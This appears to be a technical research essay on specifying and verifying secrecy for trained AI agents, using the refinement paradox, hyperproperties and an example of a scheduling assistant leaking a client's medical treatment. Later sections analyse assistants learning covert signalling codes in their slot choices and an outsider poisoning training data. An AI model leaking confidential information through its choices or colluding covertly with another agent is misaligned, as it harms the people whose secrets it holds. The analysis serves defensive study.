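Dalrymple turned to boundaries in search of a safety requirement simpler than human values as a whole. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes a January 2023 comment in which Dalrymple's favorite candidate was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". In a published dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Dalrymple hopes to formalize prohibitions against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. The boundaries would mainly be those of humans, and to some degree those of animals, plants and perhaps institutions.

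Consent is a known gap in this plan. In Dalrymple's example, a patient agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumor, but an overzealous protector of boundaries stops the blade, and the patient can do nothing about it. Dalrymple thinks Critch's idea of *boundary protocols*, which would let people open their boundaries by agreement, would be strictly better than boundaries alone, but did not see how to work out the mathematics. According to *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, part of a 2023 explanation of Dalrymple's plan, the system could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably could not ensure that they don't die of cancer, because cancer is inside the boundary.

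Dalrymple later launched a research program at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and has since become its technical advisor. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program has £59 million and now focuses on tools that AI agents can use to produce mathematically verified software, mainly for cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann, the program's current director, describes specifications that can include claims about probabilities and comparisons with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A language for such specifications can already express more than one that only describes single runs, but a secrecy rule needs a different comparison, with what the system would have done if the secret had been different.

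### Do Markov blankets pick out agents?

Protecting people's boundaries automatically requires finding them first. Critch describes a boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that statistically separates two other sets. Once you know the state of the blanket, the inside tells you nothing more about the outside, and vice versa. Critch's version is approximate because real boundaries leak a little, and directed because it distinguishes perceptions from actions.

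*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) presents an objection from Sam Eisenstat. It considers a model of the world as a network, with one node for the contents of each small region of space at each moment. A blanket is a fixed set of nodes in this network. A modeler can easily draw one around an agent that sits still or moves along a known path. But if the agent is a grasshopper that may jump left or right depending on what it sees, no fixed set of nodes can contain all of the grasshopper and nothing else. Finding out which way it jumped doesn't help, because the blanket has to be fixed before the values of the model's variables are known. The modeler could instead give the grasshopper its own node wherever it goes, but would first have to identify the grasshopper without using the blanket.

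The researcher John Wentworth replied that this reading of "Markov blanket" is too narrow. The blanket can be any random variable, not just a set of nodes, as long as the inside and the outside are independent given its value. "The temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is" is such a variable, even though the region it describes changes. Demski accepted the point but saw a problem. Critch needs the boundary to have causal properties, so that one part counts as input and another as output, and variables with no clear relation to a causal network may not have those properties. The title of Demski's post was for a time labeled "no longer endorsed", which Demski later replaced with "Unless they're non-causal; see comments". The original argument therefore fails against Markov blankets in general but still applies to those built directly from a causal model of physics.

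The same dispute exists in biology and philosophy, where the neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets popular. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* argues that this literature confuses a tool for statistical inference with a physical boundary. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) responds to critics with blankets that move with an object, and argues that these can apply to flames and organisms, the usual counterexamples.

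Simulations suggest a difficulty besides movement. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) examined simulated chemical spots that copy themselves, a little like simple organisms. Accounting for the chemical flow across a spot's edge removed only about 38 percent of the linear dependence between inside and outside. In a check that included nonlinear dependence, accounting for the flow appeared to increase the dependence. A thicker band around the spot may separate inside from outside, but diffusion would produce the same effect around any region of the fluid, so the band doesn't distinguish an organism from its surroundings.

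*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) tried to find agents in unlabeled simulation data by grouping variables that share information and then testing whether each group has a blanket, allowing a small leak. When agents interacted or shared resources, the program quickly merged them into one. This is a problem for the scheduling example, because a client and an assistant who share a calendar interact constantly. A program that merged them would classify the assistant's offers as the client's own actions, which is one of the two ways of drawing the boundary that give the leak zero exfiltration.

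The calendar also illustrates a doubt the researcher Scott Garrabrant raised with Critch about dividing the boundary into active and passive parts. Garrabrant expects that both sides, or neither, will control some features. If the client and the supplier can both edit a calendar entry, for example, it's hard to say whether the entry is the client's action or the client's perception. Critch would assign each feature according to how much each side controls it, using a standard method for dividing credit. Garrabrant finds a forced division too approximate.

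These problems are serious for a system that must find and protect the boundary of every person, including people whom nobody has described to it. They matter much less for a scheduling assistant, because its developers already know who the client is, which fact is secret and what the supplier can see. They can measure the leak without first finding the client in a model of physics.

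## Why a boundary requirement can be lost inside its own specification

Once developers have stated a secrecy requirement precisely, they can check whether the specification meets it. For most requirements that check is enough, because refinement normally preserves whatever they have proved about the specification. Secrecy is an exception, because a specification can meet the requirement while some of its refinements break it.

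### The refinement paradox

Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982 for deterministic machines, which respond to a given series of inputs in only one way. Such a machine has no open choices, so a refinement that still accepts every input has nothing to remove. The problem arose when researchers extended noninterference to systems with open choices. Accounts differ on who noticed it first. Mantel's *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (2001) points to a 1989 paper by Jeremy Jacob, Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* credits a 1988 paper by Jacob, and McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving* (1994) credits Daryl McCullough.

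Morgan calls the problem the Refinement Paradox. In the standard example, a program has a hidden number h and a visible number v, both from a set T. A programmer may implement "choose v from T", which reveals nothing about h, as "set v to h", which reveals h completely.

Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It meets the requirement that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret, because 0 and 1 are both possible whatever the secret is. But one of its refinements always outputs the secret, which breaks the requirement. The option to output the secret adds no runs, since the secret is either 0 or 1. The system therefore has the same list of runs as one that can only choose between 0 and 1, so the list does not show that one of its instructions leaks the secret.

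Morgan (2009), in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering*, gives an even simpler version. If a specification allows a secret to have either of two values, a refinement may allow only one, and the value is then no longer secret. For example, a program that may pick any password could be refined into one that always picks the same password. This version doesn't affect the scheduling assistant, because it can't choose whether the client is ill.

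A designer can cause a leak of this kind accidentally. In Mantel's example, a system has two visible events, A and B, and one secret event. Each can happen at most once, in any order, so someone who watches A and B learns nothing about the secret event. The designer then adds a rule that B may happen only after A or the secret event. Anyone who sees B before seeing A now knows that the secret event has occurred, even though the rule seems only to restrict the order of events.

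In *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, Jaeger and Hardin (2009) specify a login system with an operation that can return all accounts in any order. Their malicious implementation sorts the list in ascending order if the administrator's password comes after a value the developer controls, and in descending order otherwise. By changing this value between calls, the developer can halve the range of possible passwords each time, so about 20 calls are enough to find one password among a million. The list always contains the right accounts, so the developer could deliver the program with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification.

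Researchers have proposed partial solutions since the early 1990s and are still working on the problem. In *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, Kammüller (2024) calls the refinement of secure information flow an "old difficult task".

### Requirements on runs and requirements on systems

*Whither Specifications as Programs* (Naumann and Ngo, 2019) compares two kinds of requirement on programs to proper spelling and suspense in a book. A reader can check the spelling one sentence at a time, but has to consider the sentences together to judge whether the book is suspenseful.

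A *trace property* is a set P of acceptable runs. A system T, which is also a set of runs, has the property if all of its runs are acceptable:

T ⊆ P

An example is the rule that a program must never write to the network after reading a file.

A *hyperproperty* is a set H of acceptable systems, and T meets it if T is one of them:

T ∈ H

Every trace property has an equivalent hyperproperty, which contains all the systems that have only acceptable runs. Some hyperproperties have no equivalent trace property, and Clarkson and Schneider found that these include every information-flow policy they examined.

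Two of these policies matter most here. *Generalized noninterference* adapts noninterference to systems with open choices:

∀ t₁, t₂ ∈ T ∃ t₃ ∈ T: secret(t₃) = secret(t₁) and seen(t₃) = seen(t₂)

Here secret(t) is the confidential input in run t, and seen(t) is everything the observer sees. In words, any possible secret can occur with any possible observation, so no observation rules out a secret.

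*Observational determinism* is stricter:

∀ t, t′ ∈ T: start(t) ~ start(t′) ⇒ t ~ t′

The symbol ~ means "looks the same to the observer". Runs that look the same at the start must look the same throughout, which leaves the secret no room to make a visible difference. (The version that Clarkson and Schneider use makes an exception for whether a run stops early, so a program could still leak something by failing to finish.)

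### The four runs

Two digits describe each run of the scheduling example. The first is the secret, which is 1 if the client is in treatment, and the second is the slot, which is 1 if the assistant offers the morning. The permissive specification allows 00, 01, 10 and 11.

| Policy | Possible runs | Generalized noninterference | Observational determinism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 00, 01, 10, 11 | Met | Broken |
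| Always morning | 01, 11 | Met | Met |
| Always afternoon | 00, 10 | Met | Met |
| Half-telltale | 00, 01, 11 | Broken | Broken |
| Telltale | 00, 11 | Broken | Broken |

The full set meets generalized noninterference because it contains every combination of secret and slot. The telltale set doesn't meet it, because if t₁ is 00 and t₂ is 11, there must also be a run with the secret of t₁ and the slot of t₂, which is 01, and the telltale assistant can't produce that run. Naumann and Ngo give a slightly larger example with eight runs, where removing four leaves a program that copies a secret bit into a public one.

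This establishes premise 5, because the supplier learns more from the narrower system, where fewer runs could explain the same observation. If all four runs are possible, a morning offer could come from 01 or 11, so the supplier can't tell whether the client is in treatment. If 01 is impossible, the same offer must come from 11, which means the client is in treatment.

McLean's argument for premise 4 also starts from a system that can produce every possible run. This system keeps its secrets, since any visible behavior is compatible with any secret. If secrecy were a trace property, some set P would contain exactly the acceptable runs, so all of this system's runs would be in P. But then every system would pass, including one that repeats each secret input as a visible output one step later. So secrecy can't be a trace property. According to McLean, this is because this kind of requirement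 is met only if the system could have done otherwise, and what it could have done is not part of the run that actually happened.

McLean's argument doesn't cover observational determinism, because removing runs never breaks it. However, the two constant assistants both satisfy it, and together they produce every run of the telltale assistant, which violates it. Premise 4 therefore holds for either definition of secrecy.

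A long log can expose a leak on its own if it covers many clients whom an auditor can compare. Suppose an assistant has booked meetings for a thousand clients, and its log shows that exactly those in treatment got mornings. An auditor would not think this a coincidence. Such a log doesn't refute the premise, though, because it is effectively a thousand short runs, and the auditor would have nothing to compare in a log about one client whose condition never changes. McLean considers a standard for judging a single run, based on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest description of a sequence. A run would count as secure if its visible events didn't help to determine its secret inputs. McLean sets this standard aside because it would sacrifice the simplicity that makes these models attractive.

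### Which requirements survive narrowing

A requirement H is *subset-closed* if every system that meets it still meets it after losing some of its runs:

if T ∈ H and T′ ⊆ T, then T′ ∈ H

Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement is safe for exactly the subset-closed requirements. Refinement here means removing runs, so if a requirement H is subset-closed, every refinement of an acceptable system is also acceptable. If H is not subset-closed, some acceptable system has an unacceptable subset, and replacing the system with that subset is a refinement that breaks H.

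All trace properties are subset-closed, because removing runs from a system that has only acceptable runs can't introduce an unacceptable one. Observational determinism is also subset-closed. A violation consists of two runs that start out looking the same and end up looking different, and removing runs can't create such a pair. The same reasoning applies to a system that splits a secret into several shares and must never output all of them, even across separate runs.

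Generalized noninterference is not subset-closed, because a violation consists of a missing run. Removing runs can also break a limit on the average response time over all runs, since losing the fastest runs raises the average.

Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, give a test that uses only the form of the requirement. If every statement about runs begins with "for all", refinement preserves the requirement. If some begin with "there exists", a refinement may remove a run that has to exist. Without further information, the requirement is then guaranteed to survive only if the refined system has exactly the same runs as before.

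The theorem covers only the removal of runs, but an implementation may also add details that the specification leaves out. In Lamport and Schneider's example, the specification describes characters on a screen and the implementation describes pixels. Developers then have to restate the requirement in terms of pixels, and the obvious translation may not cover everything an observer can now see. In Jaeger and Hardin's login system, for example, a malicious implementation can wait 10 or 20 units of time depending on the password, even if the specification fixes the order of the account list. A subset-closed requirement on the list doesn't prevent this, because the delay is not part of the list.

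### A dilemma and three ways out

A subset-closed requirement that accepts the set of all four runs must also accept the telltale pair, 00 and 11, because the pair is a subset of the four. So no requirement that is preserved under every narrowing can accept the permissive specification and forbid the telltale policy. The same is true of any specification with a leaking refinement, however many secrets and actions it involves.

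In the terms Dräger and colleagues use for controllers, a multi-strategy that allows both slots in both states can't be sound for secrecy, because the telltale strategy complies with it.

A subset-closed requirement also rules out more than it may seem to. Suppose it forbids the telltale pair and the opposite pair, 01 and 10, which reveals just as much. It must then reject every set that contains either pair, including the full set and all four sets of three runs. Of the nine kinds of policy for this example, only "always morning" and "always afternoon" remain. The requirement must reject even the fair coin, which reveals nothing, because the coin can produce the same runs as the permissive specification.

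Developers can respond in three ways:

1. They can reject the permissive specification and insist on a requirement that survives any narrowing. Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf, in *Non-interference through Determinism*, take this approach.
2. They can keep the permissive specification but restrict how anyone may narrow it. Morgan, for example, allows only refinements that preserve the observer's ignorance.
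3. They can allow any narrowing and check each policy that results.

Mantel considered it very poor practice to leave the check until the end of development. If secrecy fails at that point, the changes needed to restore it may make the system useless and waste all the earlier work. The objection is weaker for trained systems, because training makes many choices at once and developers must evaluate the finished policy anyway. But they would need to repeat the check whenever further training changed the policy.

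Adding probabilities to the specification is not a separate solution, because a developer who specifies a fair coin flip has rejected the permissive specification. McIver and Morgan point out in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* that a fair coin flip can be refined only to itself, whereas an open choice can be refined to either option. "Offer either slot" and "flip a fair coin" allow the same four runs, but only the first leaves a programmer or a training process anything to decide.

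### Is it really a paradox?

The computer scientist A. W. Roscoe thought that the permissive specification was never secure. McIver and Morgan quote his remark that it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure if it is allowed to behave as though it were insecure. On this view, refinement only exposes a fault already in the specification, and the mistake was to accept a definition of secrecy that the specification could meet.

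McIver and Morgan also deny that there is a paradox, but for a different reason. Refinement preserves only the properties that its definition covers, and ordinary refinement covers neither secrecy nor speed. A slow program can be a correct refinement of a fast one, and nobody finds this paradoxical. Morgan says in the 2009 paper that defining refinement requires first deciding which properties an implementation must inherit. If secrecy matters, the definition can include it.

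Their measure of leakage nevertheless leads to Roscoe's conclusion about the permissive specification. They define a program's leakage as the largest possible drop in the observer's uncertainty about the secret, across all initial probabilities and all ways of settling the open choices. For a program that may set a visible variable to any value, this is the number of bits in the secret or in the visible variable, whichever is smaller. With one secret bit and two slots, "offer either slot" therefore leaks one bit by this measure, the same as the telltale policy.

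Jaeger and Hardin think that "paradox" may be an overstatement because refinement concerns only a program's inputs and outputs, treating the program as a black box, while confidentiality restricts how the program arrives at a result. Naumann and Ngo count secrecy among the requirements that directly concern observable behavior. They seem to be right about the scheduling example, since two assistants that offer the same slots to the same clients reveal the same amount, however they reach their decisions. An auditor could detect the telltale policy without looking inside the assistant, by changing the client's medical status and checking whether the offered slot changes. Jaeger and Hardin's distinction is more convincing for delays and other side effects that a black-box description usually omits.

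Roscoe's standard can also be too strict. Murray and Lowe, in *On Refinement−Closed Security Properties and Nondeterministic Compositions*, note that some refinements of an abstract system don't correspond to any implementation that could exist. A requirement that must hold for every refinement can then fail because of a violation that will never happen. Suppose a company offers only two versions of its assistant, one that always offers mornings and one that always offers afternoons. Together they can produce all four runs, including the telltale pair, but neither version leaks anything.

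Whether it is reasonable to require every refinement to keep the secret depends on what determines the open choices. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a scheduler, the part of a computer system that decides which task runs next. If secret information can't influence the scheduler, its choices may vary without revealing anything. McIver and Morgan report a similar proposal by Gavin Lowe, to distinguish open choices that someone with access to the secret can control from those that they can't. The choices of a scheduling assistant that reads the client's calendar are of the first kind. Its training can produce a policy that uses the medical information, so the telltale refinement could really exist. If neither the assistant nor its training had access to anything that correlates with the treatment, the same permissive specification would be harmless.

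## When optimization makes a choice depend on hidden information

The telltale policy is one of several refinements that the scheduling specification allows, and training might never select it. Premise 3 is only that the selected policy can depend on a secret. How likely this is varies with the cause. Training may settle an unimportant choice arbitrarily, and differently for different clients. Using the secret may earn reward. A policy that never sees the secret may respond to something correlated with it, another agent may learn to read the policy's actions, or the secret may have been in the training data.

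### Ties

Suppose m actions are equally good whatever the secret is, and the secret has k possible values. A deterministic policy picks one of these actions for each value, so there are mᵏ policies, and only m of them pick the same action for every value. With four free slots and ten possible diagnoses, only 4 of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies ignore the diagnosis. If all ten diagnoses are equally common, the slot chosen by a random policy reveals on average about 1.75 bits of information about the diagnosis, out of a maximum of two.

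Constant policies are probably much more common than the count suggests, because learning doesn't pick policies at random. The count would be a fair guide only if the system settled the tie separately for each diagnosis, as a program with a separate table entry for each one might. A neural network uses mostly the same parameters for all its inputs, so what it learns from one client tends to affect its choices for others. Networks also tend to learn simple rules more readily than complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. A policy table for ten diagnoses takes 20 bits to write down, while "always the first slot" takes two. Simplicity bias is weaker protection against "morning if the client is in treatment", which is also a short rule. The original example, with one bit and two slots, has only four deterministic policies, all of them short, and two of them reveal the bit.

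Chance strongly affects which action a trained system prefers. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, a 2021 paper on agents that must cooperate with strangers, gives the example of robots that learn in pairs to avoid each other. Each pair learns at random to swerve left or right, so robots from different pairs crash half the time. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured a related effect in agents that play Atari games. A single learning update changed the preferred action in about 10 percent of states, which practitioners had guessed would take about 1,000 updates. In the game Pong, about 5 percent of preferred actions still changed with each update after the agent's performance had leveled off.

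Most of these changes were not between equivalent actions, so they are evidence of arbitrary choice in general more than of tie-breaking. They still suggest that an assistant's preferred slot for a given client could depend on when training stopped. The preference could also depend on other clients, because an update changes a network's outputs even for situations outside the latest batch of examples, as *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes.

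Two theoretical results point in opposite directions on what happens to equally good options during training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that adjusts its probabilities step by step to increase its average reward. For two outcomes i and j with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, they derive

d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

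where A is an outcome's *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's current average. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more probable one pulls further ahead. A small initial difference or some sampling noise can therefore decide which one wins.

Suppose an untrained assistant sometimes offers occupied slots, which earn no reward. When it offers a free slot, it chooses the morning 52 percent of the time for clients in treatment and 48 percent of the time for others, so the choice carries only about 0.001 bits about whether a client is in treatment. If training amplifies the leading option for each kind of client, the assistant gradually becomes the telltale assistant, even though the reward doesn't depend on treatment. The formula also implies that the lead stops growing if all outcomes earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. Amplification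 therefore requires a worse option that the policy is still learning to avoid, a limit that Sinha and colleagues neglect when they call collapse inevitable.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves a more reassuring result for rewards that only distinguish success from failure. Under certain conditions, training converges to the fully successful policy closest to the starting one in *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. This closest policy is the starting policy with the failures removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up in proportion. The assistant would then keep its 52 and 48 percent, and the leak would stay at 0.001 bits.

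The results differ because the learning steps differ. In their proof, Shenfeld and colleagues model learning as repeatedly selecting the policy's own successes and refitting the policy to them, which preserves the proportions among successes. In their experiments, language models stayed closer to their starting point under reinforcement learning than under fine-tuning on fixed examples. But a model can stay close overall and still change completely in one minor choice. In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, an agent on a grid with four equally good regions almost always ended up in the same one.

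That agent's training included an *entropy bonus*, extra reward for spreading probability over several actions. In theory, this should prevent leaks from ties, because an even split among actions with the same reward maximizes the bonus and is the same for every value of the secret. Sinha and colleagues argue that a bonus opposes the pressure to collapse without removing it, but their formula leaves out the bonus. Including it gives a unique optimum without that collapse, though their experiment shows that practical training may not reach it. They propose dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current frequency, so that probabilities become proportional to rewards. Their goal is more varied results, but the method would also remove the dependence on a secret whenever the rewards don't depend on it.

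### When using the secret pays

Suppose clients in treatment are slightly less likely to cancel morning meetings, and other clients are slightly less likely to cancel afternoon ones. Morning and afternoon are then no longer tied, and an assistant that learns from completed meetings can do better by using the secret of whether a client is in treatment.

For a single decision, let B(s) be the set of actions that earn the most reward when the secret is s. A secret-free policy can be optimal exactly when the same action belongs to B(s) for every possible s. If there is such an action, always taking it is optimal. If there isn't, every action is suboptimal for some value of the secret. A secret-free policy takes each action with the same probability whatever the secret is, so it loses reward for at least one value, even if it randomizes.

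In the example, B(s) contains only the morning for clients in treatment and only the afternoon for others, so every optimal policy depends on whether the client is in treatment. If the assistant can also offer noon, and noon is as good for each client as the better of the other two slots, then always choosing noon is optimal and reveals nothing. Giving the assistant more options can therefore remove the incentive to reveal who is in treatment, but the policy that reveals it remains equally good, and training might still select it.

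In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use the term *response incentive* for the case without a shared best action. A variable has a response incentive if all optimal policies respond to it. Otherwise, some optimal policy ignores the variable, but others may still respond to it, for example when actions tie for best.

Some systems are meant to respond to hidden information. *adaPARL* (Taherisadr, Stavroulakis and Elmalaki, 2023) discusses thermostats that learn when to run the heating or air conditioning from whether people are home and what they are doing. The best command differs between an empty house and an occupied one, so someone who sees only the commands can work out the household's routine. In the scheduling example, the gain from using the secret may be tiny, but a perfect optimizer would use it for any gain at all.

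### How a KL penalty limits the leak

Developers often don't want a perfect optimizer. They add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, as in the usual method for training language models. For a given secret s, the trained policy π then maximizes

Σₐ π(a|s) r(s, a) − β Σₐ π(a|s) ln(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

where r is the reward, π_ref is the reference policy, and the second sum is the KL divergence between the two policies. The weight β is what the earlier formula for language models called λ. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation. The probabilities must add up to one, so the calculation includes a multiplier μ for that constraint. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

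r(s, a) − β (ln(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) + 1) + μ = 0

Since μ is the same for every action, solving for π gives

π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows why no other policy does as well. For any policy π, the objective equals β(ln Z(s) − KL(π‖π\*)), and the divergence is positive unless π is π\*.

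If neither the reward nor the reference policy depends on s, nothing on the right-hand side of the solution does, so the optimal policy can't either. This holds even if many actions are tied.

If the reward does depend on the secret, β determines how much the policy leaks. Suppose the assistant earns a bonus of 0.1 when the slot matches a fair secret bit, and the reference policy is a fair coin. The probability of a match is then 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1/β)).

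| β | Probability of a match | Information in one offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.002 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.16 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.999 bits |

With β = 1, the supplier would need about 1,100 independent offers to guess the bit with 95 percent accuracy, but one offer is practically enough with β = 0.01. The bonus is the same in both cases, and an assistant that ignored the secret would lose only 0.05 of reward per booking on average.

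If the reference policy depends on the secret, training can cause a large leak even when the reward doesn't depend on it. For example, a reference assistant might offer an occupied slot 98 percent of the time. The other 2 percent of the time, it offers the morning to clients in treatment and the afternoon to others. Each offer reveals 0.02 bits on average about whether the client is in treatment. Training with a reward of 1 for any free slot and β = 0.1 makes the assistant offer a free slot 99.8 percent of the time. It still chooses between morning and afternoon as the reference policy did, so its offers now reveal 0.998 bits on average, about fifty times as much.

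Real training may also miss the theoretical optimum. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) tested several ways of computing the penalty's effect on each update. Some didn't bring the policy closer to the optimum, and one led to a different policy. Dymetman notes that some recent methods drop the penalty.

Training also isn't guaranteed to preserve the original model's balance among valid answers if the model can't represent the optimal policy exactly. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for a task with three valid answers and two invalid ones. One gives a valid answer 93 percent of the time and nearly keeps the original balance. The other gives a valid answer 98 percent of the time but gives the same answer 88 percent of the time. When β is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective. This doesn't make the favored answer depend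 on a secret.

### Several steps

The condition about shared best actions changes when one decision affects later ones. The formula for the optimal policy keeps its form, but *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) and *Advantage Matching* (2026) replace the immediate reward with a long-run value, which includes expected future rewards and penalties. This can break a tie between actions with the same immediate reward. For example, if both slots earn the same today but clients in treatment later cancel more of their afternoon meetings, the slots' long-run values depend on whether the client is in treatment.

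When a task has several steps, the incentive to use the secret can also disappear. Suppose the assistant first chooses between a video call and a meeting in person, then chooses a slot, and earns 1 if the client can manage that slot and 0 otherwise. In person, clients in treatment can manage only the morning and other clients only the afternoon, so no slot is best for everyone. By video, everyone can manage both slots. An assistant that always arranges a video call in the morning therefore earns the maximum and reveals nothing, because it never reaches a situation where the treatment matters.

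A secret-free policy therefore needs a shared best action only in the situations it reaches. If a video call gives a reward of only 0.9, the optimal assistant meets in person and lets the slot depend on the treatment. Ignoring the secret then reduces the reward by 0.1 per meeting.

*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes a training method that gives an agent this kind of foresight. One agent knows the goal, and another can only watch it act. The first agent's reward includes a bonus or a penalty for the information its actions reveal about the goal. Each update changes how much the agent reveals in its present situation and steers it toward future situations where it will reveal more or less. With a penalty, the agent can learn to avoid situations where its best action would reveal the goal. An assistant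 with an ordinary reward would choose the video call only if that choice happened to earn enough reward.

### Correlates of the secret

A developer could withhold the medical field from the assistant, but the calendar may contain much of the same information. Suppose half of all clients are in treatment, and 80 percent of them have a regular weekly gap in their calendars, compared with 10 percent of other clients. An assistant that offers the morning whenever it sees such a gap reveals 0.40 bits per offer about whether a client is in treatment, even though it has no medical data. No policy can reveal more about the secret than its inputs contain, but this limit is useful only if the inputs contain little information about the secret.

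Everitt and colleagues give an example of how a payoff creates this kind of dependence. A university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the example, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and gender affects neither. The model has no incentive to respond to gender, even though gender is one of its inputs. It can have an incentive to respond to race, which is not an input, because the high school is useful for predicting grades. Removing the high school from the inputs removes this incentive, but it also removes information that helps predict grades.

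Once the model knows the high school, race would not improve its predictions. Race therefore has no *value of information*, which is what a decision-maker would gain by observing a variable. A *response incentive* instead concerns whether the variable influences optimal decisions. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the opposite case with a pilot who would benefit from knowing the altitude but can't respond to it because the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. A developer who shows that an assistant would gain nothing from seeing the medical field has therefore not shown that its choices are independent of the client's health.

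### A receiver that learns the code

The supplier may also have an assistant, and the two assistants may learn together. Suppose both receive reward when a meeting goes ahead, and the supplier's assistant could arrange a backup if it knew which clients were likely to cancel because of treatment. The assistants then receive more reward if the choice of slot reveals the treatment, even when both slots are equally good for the client.

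*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes how agents can embed signals in ordinary actions while other agents learn to read them. These signals are often ambiguous, and the methods often perform worse than explicit messages because the same action has to serve the task and carry information. When several actions are equally good for the task, that conflict disappears, since the sender can signal by choosing among them without doing the task any worse.

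Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, calculate how much an agent can communicate this way. The receiver sees the state of the environment but not the agent's actions. The highest reliable rate, in bits per action, is the maximum over policies of

I(X; S⁺ | S)

where X is the action, S is the current state and S⁺ is the next state. If the agent must also earn a certain reward, the rate may be lower. But if the supplier's assistant can see which of two equally good slots the client's assistant chose, each booking can carry a full bit at no cost.

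In that system, the sender receives a message to transmit and learns to encode it. This shows that the channel exists, but not that two scheduling assistants would find it by themselves. As long as the slots carry no information, the supplier's assistant gains nothing by watching them, and the client's assistant gains nothing by signaling. A small accidental dependence, like the difference between 52 and 48 percent, could get them started. From then on, both would earn more by making the signal clearer.

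The code could be "morning means treatment" or the reverse, and different training runs might settle on different ones. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) illustrates how badly arbitrary conventions work with strangers. In its example, two agents must choose the same lever, and several levers give the same top reward. An agent that picks one of these with an unfamiliar partner gets only 0.11 of the full reward on average. A person who watches a few bookings might likewise be unable to read the code at first, but a supplier who keeps records would need only a few clients with known conditions to work it out.

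### Secrets in the training data

A secret can also affect an assistant before its first run. Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on one client's past bookings, which are all in the morning because of the client's treatment. The assistant then offers everyone morning times. No run takes the treatment as an input, and "always morning" satisfies both generalized noninterference and observational determinism. But a supplier can infer the treatment from a single offer if they know whose bookings the company used and that the client would otherwise have booked afternoons.

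To test whether a choice depends on a secret that arrives at run time, an auditor keeps the policy fixed and changes the client. If the secret is in the training data, the auditor has to change the data and train another model. Because chance also affects training, the auditor may need several models from each dataset to tell a real effect from noise.

The amount of information that can leak also depends on whether the secret comes from training or from run time. A deployed model can't reveal more about its training data than its parameters contain, no matter how many offers it makes. In this example, the supplier can learn one bit about one client. An assistant that uses run-time secrets can reveal a new bit with every new client. A KL penalty doesn't protect a training secret if the reference policy already learned it in its own training.

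This complicates the earlier case of a company with two harmless versions of its assistant, one for mornings and one for afternoons. McIver and Morgan count such a specification, "always 0, or always 1", as secure. This is right if whoever chooses the version doesn't know the secret. But if training determines the version and the training data contain the secret, the choice can reveal it.

### Is training a worst-case chooser?

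Refinement theory usually assumes that an open choice may be settled in the most harmful way. McIver and Morgan call such choices "demonic". A developer might object that a learning algorithm isn't adversarial, because it optimizes for reward and usually nobody rewards it for informing the supplier.

This objection has some merit for ties. If the secret is a fair bit and two slots are equally good, the worst policy leaks one bit. A policy chosen at random from the four deterministic ones leaks half a bit on average. Exact optimization with a KL penalty leaks nothing, provided that neither the reward nor the reference policy depends on the bit. A developer who considered only the worst case would expect a leak of one bit in all three cases.

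The objection is much weaker when using the secret earns reward. With the bonus of 0.1 and β = 0.01, the optimal policy leaks 0.999 bits, almost as much as an adversary could achieve, even though the bonus does not depend on what the supplier learns. If the supplier's assistant is trained alongside the client's, training may even reward the leak directly.

A less extreme approach is to limit what the chooser can do. Alvim, for example, considers only "admissible" schedulers, where a scheduler is whatever settles the open choices. For a trained assistant, the limits would have to come from evidence about its reward, inputs, reference policy and training data. A developer with good evidence on all four could reasonably stop assuming the worst. But an outsider may be able to influence training, as the malicious developer in Jaeger and Hardin's login example influenced the implementation. A supplier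 who could add a few hundred bookings to the training data might make the assistant offer mornings to clients in treatment, even if every added booking was in a permitted slot.

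## What trained systems have done with hidden information

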